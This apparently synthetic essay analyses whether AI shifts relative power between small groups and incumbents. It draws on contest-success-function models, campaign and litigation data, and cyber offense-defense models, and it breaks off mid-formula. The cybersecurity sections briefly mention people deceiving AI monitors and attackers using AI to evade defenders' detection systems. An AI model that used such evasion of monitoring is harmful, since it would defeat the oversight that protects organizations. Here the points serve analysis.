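# Relative and absolute advantage when incumbents and small groups adopt the same AI

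## The argument and its terms

An organization's absolute advantage from a new technology is how much more it can do than before, and its relative advantage is how much more it can do than a rival, which may have bought the same technology. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) need both measures because AI lowers the price of expert work that small groups could rarely afford, but large companies and governments can buy AI too. A start-up, a protest movement or a criminal gang may therefore become far more capable and still have no better chance against its opponents.

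In a hypothetical example, a firm of three people and a company of 3,000 compete to sell scheduling software to hospitals. Hospitals buy the software by tender, and every bid needs legal, financial and security sections. None of the three is a lawyer, and they manage two bids a year against the competitor's 60. Then both firms subscribe to the same AI service, and the small firm now writes ten bids a year and the competitor 300. Five times the output is a large change for three people, but they still write only one in every 31 bids. If hospitals choose among bids as they did before, the small firm's share of the contracts will stay about the same.

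Now suppose that hospitals hold only 60 tenders a year and that the competitor was already bidding in every one. It can use the AI service to improve its bids or save on staff, but it has no more tenders to enter. The small firm's ten bids are now one in seven of the total, so its position relative to the competitor has improved unless better bids win the competitor more contracts. The two cases involve the same service but differ in what was limiting the competitor.

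In both versions the small firm gained absolute capability, which is what an actor can do, whatever others can do. Only in the version with 60 tenders did it gain relative power, its ability to prevail over a particular rival when their aims conflict. Relative power makes sense only with the rival named: the same three people could gain on a mid-sized firm that ignores AI while losing ground to the giant. (David Ricardo's absolute and comparative advantage in trade is a different distinction. It explains why two countries both gain by specializing and exchanging goods, whereas relative power concerns parties who want incompatible things.)

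A bottleneck is the scarce input that limits what an actor can achieve, so that more of anything else adds little. The small firm's bottleneck was legal and financial writing, so a fourth programmer would not have helped it bid. AI eases such bottlenecks through cheaper cognition, meaning the fall in the cost of expert work, analysis, writing, programming and coordination. Nathan Sanders, a data scientist, and Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, compare the change to the steam engine in an August 2026 piece listed among Schneier on Security's *Essays* (2026). They say people can now do cognitive work outside their bodies at scale, as they once learned to do with mechanical work. They expect the technology to take years, if not decades, to spread through businesses and governments.

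A small group here means a start-up, movement, campaign, criminal gang or armed group with few people and little capital. An incumbent is an organization that already holds a strong position, such as a large firm, a governing party or a state. The term covers size, age and authority, though an organization often has one without the others. Size means staff, money and customers, and an organization with more of these has more for AI to multiply. Age tends to bring old software, settled procedures and people with something to lose from change. Authority is the legal right to command, backed by force. Dean Ball's *These Parchment Barriers* describes political power as the monopoly on legitimate force, and adds that it has always depended on the cooperation of soldiers, police, officials and taxpayers.

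OpenAI is large and young, but it has no authority over anyone except its own employees. A new head of government has full authority but must exercise it through a civil service so large and layered that it is hard to steer. *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, a pseudonym, 2026) puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future at about 23 percent, but gives routes led only by the head of an AI company about 8 percent. Both figures are largely gut estimates. The second is low because a company would have to get past its own government, which has the means to stop it.

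### The argument

1. Small groups and incumbents can obtain the same AI.
2. Incumbents' capability grows by at least as large a proportion as small groups' capability does.
3. What matters is the outcome of a conflict with a rival.
4. Therefore, removing a small group's bottleneck need not shift power.

The gap between two sides can widen even when they grow at the same rate. If one side starts at 10 and the other at 100, and both double, the ratio stays at one to ten but the gap grows from 90 to 180. Schneier gives an example in *AI Is a Power Amplifier*, an interview on Schneier on Security. He says AI can help people commit tax fraud, and the amount is "kind of proportional to your income", so everyone who cheats gets more out of it, but the rich get the most.

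In computer security, both sides may gain from AI without either getting ahead. If attackers use a powerful model to break into systems, defenders probably need one as good, and vice versa, as Noahpinion's *What if a few AI companies end up with all the money* points out. Each side then has a better tool but pays more, and only the company that sells the model is sure to come out ahead.

The conclusion is modest, since "need not" requires only one possible case and the tender story with 300 bids is one. The dispute is over how often the premises are all true at once, and people who doubt them have different reasons.

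The assumption of equal access can be disputed on factual grounds, though the evidence does not all favour one side. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic withheld its Claude Mythos Preview model from the public and offered it to selected companies, which favours incumbents. In June, Schneier recounts, it shut off another model, Fable, for everyone after the US government barred foreign nationals from using it. Groups that can obtain a model may also choose not to use it. American campaigns in both parties now rely on AI, according to The Decoder's *US campaigns now run on AI at nearly every step*, but progressive groups report getting angry emails about it, while Republican strategists meet less resistance from their own side. Sanders worries that whole factions will refuse to use AI, leaving their opponents with capabilities the factions lack.

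Objections to proportional gain come from economics and the study of organizations. Incumbents may adopt late, lose much of the benefit inside their own hierarchies, or avoid products that would undercut what they already sell. The Peace Research Institute Oslo commentary *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* says autocracies are "not simply collecting a dividend" from AI. China's Zero Trust system is an example. It compared records across more than 150 state databases and identified 8,700 officials as suspected embezzlers or nepotists, the political scientist Seva Gunitsky writes in Hegemon's *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, but local governments began rolling it back in 2019 under pressure from the bureaucrats it was watching. Incumbents may also gain more than proportionally, since they own complementary assets, such as customers,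 private data and armed force, that can make the same AI worth more to them.

A critic can grant all of that and still reject the third premise, because much of what people want from AI involves no rival. A city councillor in Porto Alegre, Brazil, used ChatGPT to help draft a bill on water infrastructure. He needed a competent bill, which didn't have to be better than anyone else's. Absolute capability is enough for goals of this kind. But these goals can be hard to identify, since a bill about water pipes can attract opponents once someone would have to pay for it.

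The remaining question is whether the inference itself holds mathematically. Even if the ratio between two sides stays fixed, the weaker side's chance of winning may depend on something else, such as the size of the gap. The result varies with the choice of contest success function, a formula that turns rival efforts into chances of winning.

### The quick and the strong

Schneier set out both sides of the dispute in 2013, nine years before ChatGPT, in *The Battle for Power on the Internet*, published on his website, Schneier on Security. The political scientist Larry Diamond had already observed in *Liberation Technology* that autocrats were learning to master the tools citizens used against them. Schneier added a mechanism, arguing that technology "magnifies power in general" but that groups adopt it at different rates. Dissidents, hackers, grassroots movements and criminals move first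 because they aren't slowed by bureaucracy, or sometimes by laws or ethics. Governments and large corporations adopt it later but have more power to magnify. When commerce moved online, criminals exploited it immediately, while the police took a decade to catch up. In Syria, dissidents used Facebook to organize, and the government used it to identify dissidents to arrest.

In *The Quick vs. the Strong* (Schneier on Security, 2017), Bruce Schneier described the contest over new technology as a battle between the quick, who can use new power sooner, and the strong, who can use it more effectively. He thought current trends favoured the strong, because a few companies controlled more and more of the internet's infrastructure and governments were legislating for more surveillance. He also called such things "cyclic" and allowed that newer technologies could tip the balance back within 20 years.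 His account explains who leads at a given stage better than it predicts who wins, because almost any outcome would fit it.

Schneier calls the delay between the quick adopting a technology and the strong adopting it the security gap. He expected it to grow because there is more technology than ever and it changes faster. This reasoning looks weak, because if innovations arrive more often but institutions take as long as ever to adopt each one, the quick will be ahead on more technologies at any moment, but not for longer on each. For each gap to lengthen, institutions would have to adopt technologies more slowly, perhaps because of a growing backlog, and Schneier offered no measurements of that.

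Much also depends on whether fast adopters can keep what they gain before others catch up. A thief keeps the money after the police learn his method, but a movement may lose its gains. In his January 2013 essay *Power And The Internet*, Schneier granted that the masses can sometimes organize around an issue and block the powerful, as when online protest helped stop SOPA and PIPA, two American anti-piracy bills. "But it doesn't last," he wrote, because the unorganized go back to being unorganized.

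*The Battle for Power on the Internet* contains a strong objection to the premise of proportional gain. Schneier argued that the internet made institutions better at what they already did, but gave dispersed groups a new ability, because they could coordinate for the first time. He thought this could invert power relations even under surveillance and censorship. A ministry with telephones, files and a chain of command coordinated somewhat better once it had email. A scattered group of dissidents went from almost no coordination to some, a change that no plausible percentage gain for the ministry could match. The pessimism of the January essay is compatible with this, because a new ability can still be hard to sustain.

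With AI the asymmetry is less clear. In 2013 Schneier thought that using the internet's power took technical expertise, which left most people stuck between the institutions and the hackers. By June 2026 he was describing AI systems as, in effect, a "universal adviser" for people who want to do harm. The expertise that once set hackers apart is therefore easier to get, and this helps the quick. But institutions were also limited by their need for human labor. In the *AI Is a Power Amplifier* interview, Schneier notes that phones and computers let governments track people without following them, but somebody still had to listen to the conversations, and AI can do that. AI may also weaken the civil service's check on political leaders. *Will AI Strengthen or Undermine Democracy?*, by Schneier and Sanders, argues that an executive who struggles to get layers of officials to act can easily change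 the instructions of a model that does their work. For a state, then, AI could be a change in kind, which on Schneier's account the internet was not.

The two men's book *Rewiring Democracy* (2025) keeps both halves of the older view. In an interview with Jacobsen, also titled *Rewiring Democracy*, Sanders says that powerful and relatively powerless people can both benefit from AI, but that the powerful have "many advantages" in getting the most from it. He contrasts colleagues in Massachusetts, who use AI to help groups agree on policy proposals, with the ruler of Dubai, who has promised to use it for a comprehensive legislative plan. Sanders lacks the authority to do that, and he says he cannot do it with the next ChatGPT, however good it is.

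Schneier's recent writing puts less weight on who adopts first and more on who builds the technology. In the Harvard Gazette's *What if we used AI to strengthen democracy?* (2026), he said that AI "as it is practiced" may further concentrate power, though it could also distribute it. In *Reclaiming AI for the Public Good* (2026), he writes that whether AI supports or diminishes human agency depends "mostly on the economic system in which it is embedded". He had already warned in January 2013 that the powerful can change the internet as well as use it. If the same is true of AI, equal access guarantees less than it seems to, because a small group may have the same product as its rival and still find that the maker designed it to serve somebody else's interests.

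### Three claims about small groups

People who are optimistic about what AI will do for small groups often treat three claims as one: that small groups gain, that they gain more than incumbents, and that they overtake incumbents. Suppose capability could be measured in units, with a small group at 10 and an incumbent at 100.

| Small group | Incumbent | Ratio | What has happened |
|---|---|---|---|
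| 20 | 200 | 1 to 10 | The small group has gained |
| 40 | 200 | 1 to 5 | It has gained more, in proportion, than the incumbent |
| 250 | 200 | 5 to 4 | It has overtaken the incumbent |

Even when the small group grows from 10 units to 40, it gains only 30, while the incumbent gains 100. "Gained more" is therefore ambiguous unless the writer specifies whether the gain is proportional or absolute.

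Schneier and Sanders write that upstart candidates now have skills that only well-funded campaigns used to have, which supports the claim that small groups gain. Schneier on Security's *AI Is Changing How Politics Is Practiced in America* (2025) goes further and predicts that AI will make the biggest difference for challengers to incumbents in safe seats. However, part of that advantage was publicity for the first candidates to try an AI robocaller or avatar, and the hundredth is unlikely to get it. The essay leaves the net result open. The boldest claim is a forecast in Davis Vanguard's *AI Could Empower Insurgent Candidates in 2026 Elections* (2026) of "a wave of candidates without big funding winning primaries". Whether a candidate has overtaken anyone also depends on the contest. Jason Palmer, a little-known Democrat who relied heavily on AI avatars, beat Joe Biden in the 2024 American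 Samoa primary but came nowhere near the nomination.

The favourite business example is Medvi, which sells weight-loss drugs online. It has two employees and had $401 million in sales in its first full year, according to PYMNTS's *The One-Person Billion-Dollar Company Is Here*, which relays a New York Times report of April 2026. Its larger rival, Hims & Hers, had 2,442 employees and $2.4 billion in revenue. Medvi's sales per employee were about 200 times as high, and its net profit margin was 16.2 percent, against 5.5 percent for Hims & Hers. But its total sales were only a sixth of its rival's, and its profit, on those margins, was about half. Forrester's *Beware The Magical Two-Person, $1 Billion AI-Driven Startup* warns that the story "looks less promising upon deeper inspection", and the headcount of two leaves out any outside firms that do the company's work. Only customers taken from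 Hims & Hers would be evidence of relative power, and the figures don't show whether Medvi took customers from its rival or found them elsewhere.

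## How equal gains affect a contest between unequal sides

If a group and a rival ten times as strong both grow fivefold, the group's chance of winning may stay the same or fall almost to zero. Which happens depends on the contest success function, the formula that turns the two sides' efforts into chances of winning. Effort can mean soldiers, advertisements or hours of legal work. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, in *Contest Functions*, compare the formula to the production functions economists use for factories, except that in a contest the inputs work against each other.

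The economist Gordon Tullock used the most common version in 1980 to study rent-seeking, the spending of firms and interest groups on winning favours from government. Economists call it the ratio form:

p₁ = e₁ᵐ / (e₁ᵐ + e₂ᵐ)

Here p₁ is side 1's chance of winning, e₁ and e₂ are the two sides' efforts, and the exponent m sets how strongly a given advantage in effort affects the chance of winning. When m is 1, a side's chance equals its share of the total effort. A side with an effort of 10 against a side with an effort of 100 therefore has a 10 in 110 chance of winning, or 9.1 percent.

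Suppose AI multiplies both sides' strengths by five. The sides now have 50 and 500, and the weaker one still wins 9.1 percent of the time, much as the small firm kept its share when both bidders for hospital contracts wrote five times as many bids. The weaker side's chance stays the same whatever the exponent, because the factor of five cancels. If AI instead adds 50 to each side, they have 60 and 150, and the weaker side's chance rises to 28.6 percent.

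AI adds equally to a small firm and a large one only if the large firm has no use for more of it or somebody rations the service. If each firm buys a single AI account, they get about the same amount of extra work, but the large firm can usually buy 50 accounts. In Schneier's account, dissidents went from almost no coordination to some while ministries only improved theirs, which is closer to addition than to multiplication.

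Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, pointed out that economists had ignored another family of formulas, in which the outcome depends on the difference between the efforts. In this difference form a side's chance is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(k × gap))

where the gap is the rival's effort minus the side's own, and k sets how much each unit of the gap counts. With k at 0.02, one of the values Hirshleifer plotted, the weaker side starts with a 14.2 percent chance. Multiplying both strengths by five stretches the gap from 90 to 450 and cuts the chance to about 0.01 percent. Adding 50 to both leaves the gap alone, and the chance with it.

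| Weaker side's chance of winning | Strengths 10 and 100 | Both multiplied by five | 50 added to both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio form (m = 1) | 9.1% | 9.1% | 28.6% |
| Difference form (k = 0.02) | 14.2% | 0.01% | 14.2% |

The unchanged entries follow from how economists define the two forms. Skaperdas (1996), in *Contest success functions*, derived both from axioms, which are properties one might want such a formula to have. The ratio form requires that the odds stay the same when every effort is multiplied by the same number, and the difference form requires that they stay the same when an equal amount is added to every effort. *New contest success functions* (2014) calls these requirements scale invariance and translation invariance. An analyst who picks the ratio form therefore assumes that equal proportional gains don't change the odds, and can't present this as a finding about AI.

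The forms are also more closely related than the table suggests. Jia and colleagues note that the ratio form is the difference form applied to the logarithm of effort. For strengths of 100 and 10, the base-10 logarithms are 2 and 1, and multiplying both strengths by five adds the same amount to each logarithm. Hwang (2009), in *Three Essays on Conflict and Cooperation*, suggests that choosing a form can be seen as choosing a unit for effort, because nobody knows the right one. This matters for AI, which is very good at increasing things that are easy to count. If ten times as many leaflets make a campaign only slightly more persuasive, the number of leaflets is a poor measure of its strength.

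### When each side chooses its effort

In practice, AI reduces the resources needed for a given amount of effort, and each side decides how much effort to make. The odds therefore depend on both sides' choices, whereas in the table, AI sets the amount of effort directly.

Take the ratio form with m equal to 1. Both sides value the prize at V, and side 1 pays c₁ for each unit of effort while side 2 pays c₂. Side 1's expected profit is its chance of winning times the prize, minus its costs:

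V × e₁ / (e₁ + e₂) − c₁e₁

It should keep adding effort until one more unit brings in only as much as it costs. Differentiating gives that condition for side 1, and the same steps give it for side 2:

V × e₂ / (e₁ + e₂)² = c₁

V × e₁ / (e₁ + e₂)² = c₂

Dividing the upper equation by the lower one leaves e₂/e₁ = c₁/c₂, so a side whose effort costs four times as much buys a quarter as much of it. Putting this back into the formula for the odds gives

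p₁ = c₂ / (c₁ + c₂)

The size of the prize cancels out, and so does any factor that the two costs share. If the small side pays 4 per unit and the large side pays 1, the small side wins 20 percent of the time, and halving both costs does not change that.

If the small side's cost falls from 4 to 1 while the large side's falls from 1 to 0.5, the small side's chance of winning is 0.5/1.5, or 33 percent. Its chance has risen because its cost fell by three-quarters and its rival's by only half, but it remains less likely to win unless its cost falls below its rival's. This pattern is plausible where a small group used to pay outside lawyers by the hour and the incumbent had lawyers on salary, but whether AI actually cuts the small group's costs by a larger proportion is an empirical question that can't be settled with the model.

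Under these equations, both sides spend the same amount, V × c₁c₂/(c₁ + c₂)². With a prize of 1,000 and costs of 4 and 1, each spends 160, leaving expected profits of 40 for the small side and 640 for the large one. If AI halves both costs, each side uses the whole saving to buy twice as much effort, so it still spends 160 and its expected profit doesn't change.

If the AI service also carries a subscription of 20, both sides are worse off, with profits of 20 and 620, and the odds are unchanged. Yet either side would do worse still by going without it alone. The small side's chance would fall to 11 percent and its profit to 12, while the large side's profit would fall to 444. This is an arms race in the economist's sense, in which each side has good reason to buy something that both would be better off without. It is also harder on the small side, which loses half of its expected profit to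 the subscription, while the large side loses 3 percent. At a price of 30, the small side would do slightly better to skip AI and accept the 11 percent chance.

Making the sides more equal raises spending further. When the small side's chance of winning rises to 33 percent, each side spends 222 instead of 160. The small side's profit rises from 40 to 111, but the large side's falls by more, so their combined profit drops.

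In the difference form, cheaper effort can start a contest between sides that were both spending nothing. Hirshleifer showed that such a peace cannot be an equilibrium in the ratio form, because the smallest effort against an idle rival raises a side's chance of winning from 50 percent to 100. In the difference form, a tiny effort brings only a tiny gain. With k at 0.04, a prize of 100 and a cost of 1 per unit, two equal sides can both spend nothing and share the prize, because the first unit of effort is worth exactly 1 to each. If AI halves that cost, they will both start spending, but each will still win half the time because they are equal.

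One side can also give up entirely in the difference form. In another of Hirshleifer's examples, with the same k and the same cost, one side values the prize at 400 and the other at 100. The keener side puts in about 66 units, and its rival puts in none but still gets a 6.7 percent share. If the cost of effort halves for both, the keener side would want to put in 85 units to keep its rival out. At that lower cost, however, the rival does better by putting in more than 85 units than by putting in none, so it competes instead of giving up. Equal cost cuts can therefore change the outcome even when relative costs stay the same.

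The odds of winning can matter even when no fight takes place. Michelle Garfinkel and Stergios Skaperdas note in their overview, *Economics of Conflict*, that people also arm to bargain and to deter. A tenant who could now plausibly contest an eviction may get a better settlement without going to court.

Cutting the weaker side's cost of effort can leave it worse off in some contests where effort changes the value of the prize. Betto and Thomas (2023) show this in *Asymmetric All-Pay Auctions with Spillovers*, for contests in which the side with the higher effort always wins and both sides pay for their effort. Effort changes the prize's value when, for example, two lobbyists donate to the same candidate in the hope of her favour. Each donation makes her more likely to be elected, which makes her favour more valuable to the other lobbyist too. The result depends on this effect, so it doesn't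 carry over to a contest for a contract of fixed value.

### What each form assumes about real conflicts

The ratio form is well supported for research races. Jia and colleagues describe a model by Baye and Hoppe in which firms run separate trials and the firm with the best idea wins. If all trials are equally promising, a firm that runs 10 of 110 trials has a 10 in 110 chance of finding the best idea. AI that lets both firms run five times as many trials won't change either firm's chance of winning, though the winning idea will probably be better.

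Economists have also used the ratio form for market share, starting with a 1958 model of advertising. There the formula gives a share of the prize instead of a chance of winning all of it. This matters because a firm with 9.1 percent of a market still has a business, but a candidate with 9.1 percent of the vote in a single-seat district has lost. The form fits less well when a firm stops advertising, because it predicts that the firm will lose all its customers, but firms usually keep some.

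For battles, Hirshleifer thought the ratio form suited open ground, full information and weapons that never lose effectiveness. He preferred the difference form where the loser can retreat to a refuge, information is poor and the winner gets tired or distracted. The two forms also differ in where extra strength helps most. In the ratio form with m at 1, a side that goes from 10 to 20 against 100 improves its chance from 9.1 to 16.7 percent, while going from 90 to 100 adds less than three points. In the difference form, the same increases add less than three points for the weak side and five for the near-equal one. Hirshleifer found the second pattern more realistic for armies, which gain most from becoming slightly larger than the enemy.

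Hwang tested these ideas on 315 battles in seventeenth-century Europe, with the number of soldiers as the measure of effort. The ratio form did slightly better than the difference form, classifying 67.6 percent of the results correctly against 65.4 percent. The estimated exponent was about 0.70. For 188 engagements of the Second World War it was about 3.42, but those data included only the ratio of the two sides' combat power, so Hwang couldn't test the difference form on them. Extended to a ten-to-one disadvantage, an exponent of 0.70 gives the weaker side a 17 percent chance of winning, and 3.42 gives it about 0.04 percent. So a small army's chances can differ greatly between two wars that both follow the ratio form, even though equal proportional growth on both sides wouldn't change its chances in either war.

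Lawsuits can take either form, depending on what the lawyers' effort produces. In a model by Skaperdas and Vaidya that Jia and colleagues discuss, a judge weighs the evidence from each side. If more effort makes each side's evidence stronger, the odds follow the ratio form. If effort instead raises the probability of finding one particular piece of evidence, the odds depend on the difference between the two sides' probabilities. AI can help in both ways, by improving a brief or by searching a million emails for the one that matters. When it is used to search, equal proportional gains soon become impossible. AI might raise a plaintiff's chance of finding the email from 10 percent to 50 percent, but a company that already had a 90 percent chance can gain at most 10 percentage points.

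Jia and colleagues say the courtroom model can extend to voters, who also have to be persuaded. Other economists have modelled election campaigns as auctions that the highest spender always wins, or have given one candidate an extra weight. That weight could represent the advantage of a familiar name, and it doesn't change when both sides gain by the same proportion.

Many conflicts end without a winner, and this also changes the effect of equal gains. Economists can allow for draws by adding a constant to the denominator of the ratio formula. If the constant is 90 and the strengths are 10 and 100, the weaker side wins 5 percent of the time, the stronger side wins 50 percent, and 45 percent of contests are draws. If both strengths are multiplied by five, the weaker side wins 7.8 percent of the time, the stronger side wins 78 percent, and draws fall to 14 percent. The weaker side wins more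 often but also loses far more often, which hurts a movement or armed group that only needed to avoid defeat.

Data seldom show which form is right. Jia and colleagues call the leading models "practically indistinguishable" with data, because the models are highly nonlinear, economists have no agreed measure of how well they fit, and the ratio and difference forms are closely related. Researchers also can't observe effort directly, so they use stand-ins such as troop numbers or money, which makes their estimates less accurate. Hwang says there is no consensus, yet anyone who builds a model has to pick a form. People who argue informally about AI and power also pick one, usually without noticing. Someone who imagines AI as one extra assistant for everybody, and judges strength by ratios, will expect small groups to catch up, while someone who imagines every existing employee becoming five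 times as productive, and looks at the gap, will expect incumbents to win easily. They could agree on every fact about the technology and still disagree, so anyone who claims that AI makes contests more even should specify what kind of gain they assume and how the contest works.

### Medical bills and lawsuits

Billing disputes between American hospitals and insurers look like an arms race in which neither side is small. A 2024 survey of large health insurers, cited in Stanford HAI's *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance*, found that 44 percent used AI in deciding claims and 37 percent in deciding whether to authorize treatment in advance. Sriparna Roy and Sneha S K report that the hospital chain HCA has described its AI tools as a response to insurers' denials and underpayments. Insurers complain that hospitals use AI to bill too aggressively, and The Daily Record's *Insurers and hospitals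 turn to new AI for age-old battle* (2026) says experts are struggling to predict a winner. Most of the evidence on costs comes from the two sides themselves. Blue Cross Blue Shield links billions in spending to AI-assisted hospital billing, while the American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026) calls claims that AI has pushed up billing "unsubstantiated" and points to an ageing patient population.

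People who go to court without a lawyer are a better test of what AI does for the weaker side. According to *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026), about three-quarters of civil cases in American state courts involve at least one such person, and in 2013, 98 percent of tenants in New York eviction cases had no lawyer. In *The New Pro Se*, Cohen-Sasson (2026) examined about 2.8 million federal civil filings from 2008 to 2025. Plaintiffs without lawyers brought 11.3 percent of the cases before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and 16.9 percent afterwards. Their share barely changed in the years before the release, then rose by about three percentage points a year. The study can't show that AI caused the rise, but the timing fits a technology that spread gradually.

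Cohen-Sasson then examined the text of 12,842 complaints in two large categories of case, flagging those with even sentence lengths, varied vocabulary and words that AI tends to overuse. Among complaints written without a court template, the flagged share rose by 13.9 percentage points over its level before ChatGPT. The flagged complaints looked more professional, with a median of 6.0 legal citations per thousand words against 4.4 in the others. But courts dismissed 61.1 percent of them, compared with 53.6 percent of the rest, and nearly half ended before the defendant formally answered. Plaintiffs won 6.4 percent of the flagged cases that reached a clear judgment and 8.4 percent of the others, but that difference means little because the flagged group had only 47 such judgments, including three wins.

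These results don't show that AI makes a case worse. People who file only because a chatbot makes it easy may have weak claims, and many of the recent cases are still pending. Cohen-Sasson also had no data on whether defendants' lawyers used AI, so the study can't show how equal access affects the odds. It does suggest that these plaintiffs lacked more than drafting help.

More people can win even if their odds stay the same. Plaintiffs without lawyers now file over 50 percent more cases each quarter than they did before ChatGPT. Cohen-Sasson points out that if the same fraction of them succeeds, more of them will win.

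## Goals that a small group can reach without overtaking anyone

Many of the things small groups want, unlike winning a lawsuit, don't require them to beat anyone. These are threshold goals, which an actor reaches once its capability passes a fixed level, whatever its rivals can do. Suppose a small group has 10 units of capability, its rival has 100, and the goal requires 40. If AI multiplies both capabilities by five, the group has 50 and reaches the goal, even though its rival now has 500 and is still ten times as capable.

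When a small group and its rival both adopt AI, the group gets closer to its goal only if the capability the goal requires stays fixed. Suppose the goal requires 40 percent of the rival's capability. If AI raises that capability from 100 to 500, the threshold rises from 40 to 200, and a group whose capability also grew fivefold is no closer than before. Success then depends on relative power. The premise that only relative power matters is therefore weakest where the rival's AI cannot raise the threshold.

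### Niches, secrets and vetoes

A firm that serves a niche needs enough customers to cover its costs. Suppose 50 dental laboratories would each pay $6,000 a year for specialized software, or $300,000 in all, and a three-person firm using AI can supply it for $250,000. A large company that would have to spend $2 million on the same product has no reason to compete. If AI cuts that cost to $200,000, the large company has a reason to enter, and the small firm must compete with it. An incumbent's AI therefore raises the threshold for success in a niche only if it makes the niche worth entering.

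An incumbent's AI is a more direct threat to a group that needs to stay hidden. Security teams collect more data than people can read and throw much of it away, according to Lohn's *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), and AI could examine more of it. The group has to avoid discovery every day, because a single discovery is enough to expose it. If the chance of discovery is 0.1 percent a day, the group has a 69 percent chance of staying hidden for a year. If AI raises the daily chance to 1 percent, that falls below 3 percent. However, some activity looks too much like normal traffic for any observer to tell them apart, and Lohn adds that people can deceive AI monitors.

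Publishing a secret is easier than hiding, because the group needs only one copy and has to succeed only once. Lohn lists leaks of incriminating data among the typical operations of hacktivists, who hack for a political cause and usually have little money or technical skill. Insiders can do a lot of damage with even less skill, because they already have access. An organization's AI can make a leak harder, for example by flagging an employee who opens unusual files. After a leak, it can help the organization dispute the document, but it can't make the contents secret again.

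A rule often sets the threshold for blocking a decision. If a measure needs two-thirds of 100 votes, 34 opponents can stop it. AI doesn't change that number, though both sides can use it to persuade the voters. Other groups block decisions by using up officials' time. If a planning office has to answer every objection to a building permit, residents who file 500 of them may delay the permit for months, but an office with its own AI might answer them all in a week. An incumbent with legal authority may also be able to change the rule.

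When a small group's goal is to cause damage, an incumbent's AI may raise the threshold for success a great deal or hardly at all. In cybersecurity, the best-studied case, the effect depends on how many entry points the defender has to watch, how much both sides invest, and how quickly the defender fixes the vulnerabilities it finds.

### One way in

A company's computer systems have many entry points, including its websites, its employees' accounts and the software it buys from suppliers. If each has a 1 percent chance of letting an attacker in, independently of the others, the attacker has an 18 percent chance of getting in through at least one of 20 entry points, and a 63 percent chance if there are 100.

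However, getting in is often only the first step. Lohn's review of the literature found nine arguments that attackers have the advantage, including that they need only one success, and nine that defenders do, including that an attacker must get past every layer of defence. If there are five layers and the attacker has an even chance at each, a single attempt succeeds about 3 percent of the time.

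AI makes it easier for an attacker to try again after failing. If each attempt has a 3.1 percent chance of success, twenty independent attempts give the attacker a 47 percent chance of succeeding at least once. But attempts are rarely independent, because a failed one can reveal the attacker's methods, and defenders share what they learn. An attacker who wants to stay in the system must also break in again each time the defender removes them.

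Whether a weaker attacker can beat a stronger defender also depends on how similar their knowledge is. In Lohn's example, a defending AI has closed off a million possible methods of attack, and an inferior attacking AI knows only a thousand. The attacker can get in if even one of its methods is missing from the defender's million, but if the defender finds everything the attacker finds, repeated attempts will not help.

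Attackers can also often choose their victims. A gang that wants a ransom from anybody can look for the school or hospital with the worst defences, so it only has to pass the lowest threshold among thousands of organizations. Spies who want one company's designs have to pass that company's threshold, which the company can raise with its own AI. The same gain in capability may therefore be worth far more to the gang than to the spies.

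### When both sides search harder

Attackers and defenders can both use AI to look for undiscovered flaws in software. An attacker benefits from finding a flaw that the defender has missed, known as a zero-day. If the defender finds the flaw too, the defender can release a fix. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe asked what happens to the number of zero-days when both sides put more effort into the search.

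Suppose a system has N flaws. The attacker's effort is enough to find A of them and the defender's is enough to find D, and each side's finds are a random selection. The defender misses a fraction (N − D)/N of all flaws, so it should miss the same fraction of those the attacker finds. The attacker can therefore expect

zero-days = A × (N − D) / N

as long as neither A nor D is greater than N. With 1,000 flaws and an attacker that always has a tenth of the defender's effort, the results are:

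| Flaws the attacker finds | Flaws the defender finds | Zero-days |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 9 |
| 50 | 500 | 25 |
| 80 | 800 | 16 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 0 |

The ratio of the attacker's effort to the defender's is the same in every row, yet fivefold growth on both sides almost triples the attacker's zero-days and tenfold growth eliminates them. In the ratio form of a contest, neither change would affect the odds. At low levels of effort the two sides mostly find different flaws, so when both search more, the attacker finds more flaws that the defender doesn't know about. Once the defender has found over half of the flaws, further growth on both sides reduces the attacker's zero-days, because the shrinking number of flaws the defender has missed outweighs the attacker's extra effort. Even so, an attacker who needs just one zero-day can expect to have at least one until the defender has found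 about 990 of the 1,000 flaws.

Garfinkel and Dafoe found the same pattern in a model of a ground invasion. A border has ten places to attack, each with room for one unit of troops, and the attacker needs more than twice the defender's strength at a place to break through. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its troops evenly, while the attacker concentrates its own. When each side has one unit in total, 0.8 of a unit gets through. The amount rises to 1.2 when each has two units and falls back to 0.8 when each has four. At five units each, nothing gets through, because the defender has half a unit at each place and the attacker can't fit more than one.

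The defender eventually gains the advantage only if it can cover everything and full cover is enough to stop an attack. Missile defence probably fails the first condition, because interceptors would get in each other's way if a ship fired enough of them to block every path. If a ship fires two interceptors at each incoming missile and each interceptor has an 80 percent chance of hitting, 4 percent of the missiles get past. That means four out of 100 or 40 out of 1,000, so growth on both sides keeps helping the attacker.

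Software may also change too quickly for defenders to find all its flaws. The model assumes that no new flaws appear during the search, but programmers keep adding code, and AI helps them add more. Garfinkel and Dafoe thought defenders would win in the long run if their tools could find most flaws faster than new ones appeared. They also showed that defenders gain if both sides' tools tend to find the same flaws, which is plausible when both use the same AI model. But nobody knows how many flaws a large system contains, so an organization can't use the formula to tell whether more searching by both sides would help or hurt it.

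NI Cyber Security Centre's *How Frontier AI Is Changing Cybersecurity*, which passes on warnings from the UK government, says that advanced AI is making attacks easier and faster in the near term but has strong potential to improve defences later. NCSC New Zealand's *A new frontier in artificial intelligence* suggests that defenders use AI to check their own code before they put it into use. This gives them a chance to search it first, because outside attackers usually can't examine it at that stage. Neither page includes measurements of which side is ahead.

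### The value of shared warnings

Garfinkel and Dafoe's model leaves out the attacker's response to the defences it meets. Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, assumes that attackers use AI both to strengthen their attacks and to make the defender's AI less effective, for example by learning to evade its detection system. He compares the effect of one more unit of attacking AI on the chance of a break-in with the effect of one more unit of defending AI. When neither side has yet invested, the ratio is

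R₀ = (α × N^ρ) / (δ₀ × s × (1 + γ × (N − 1)))

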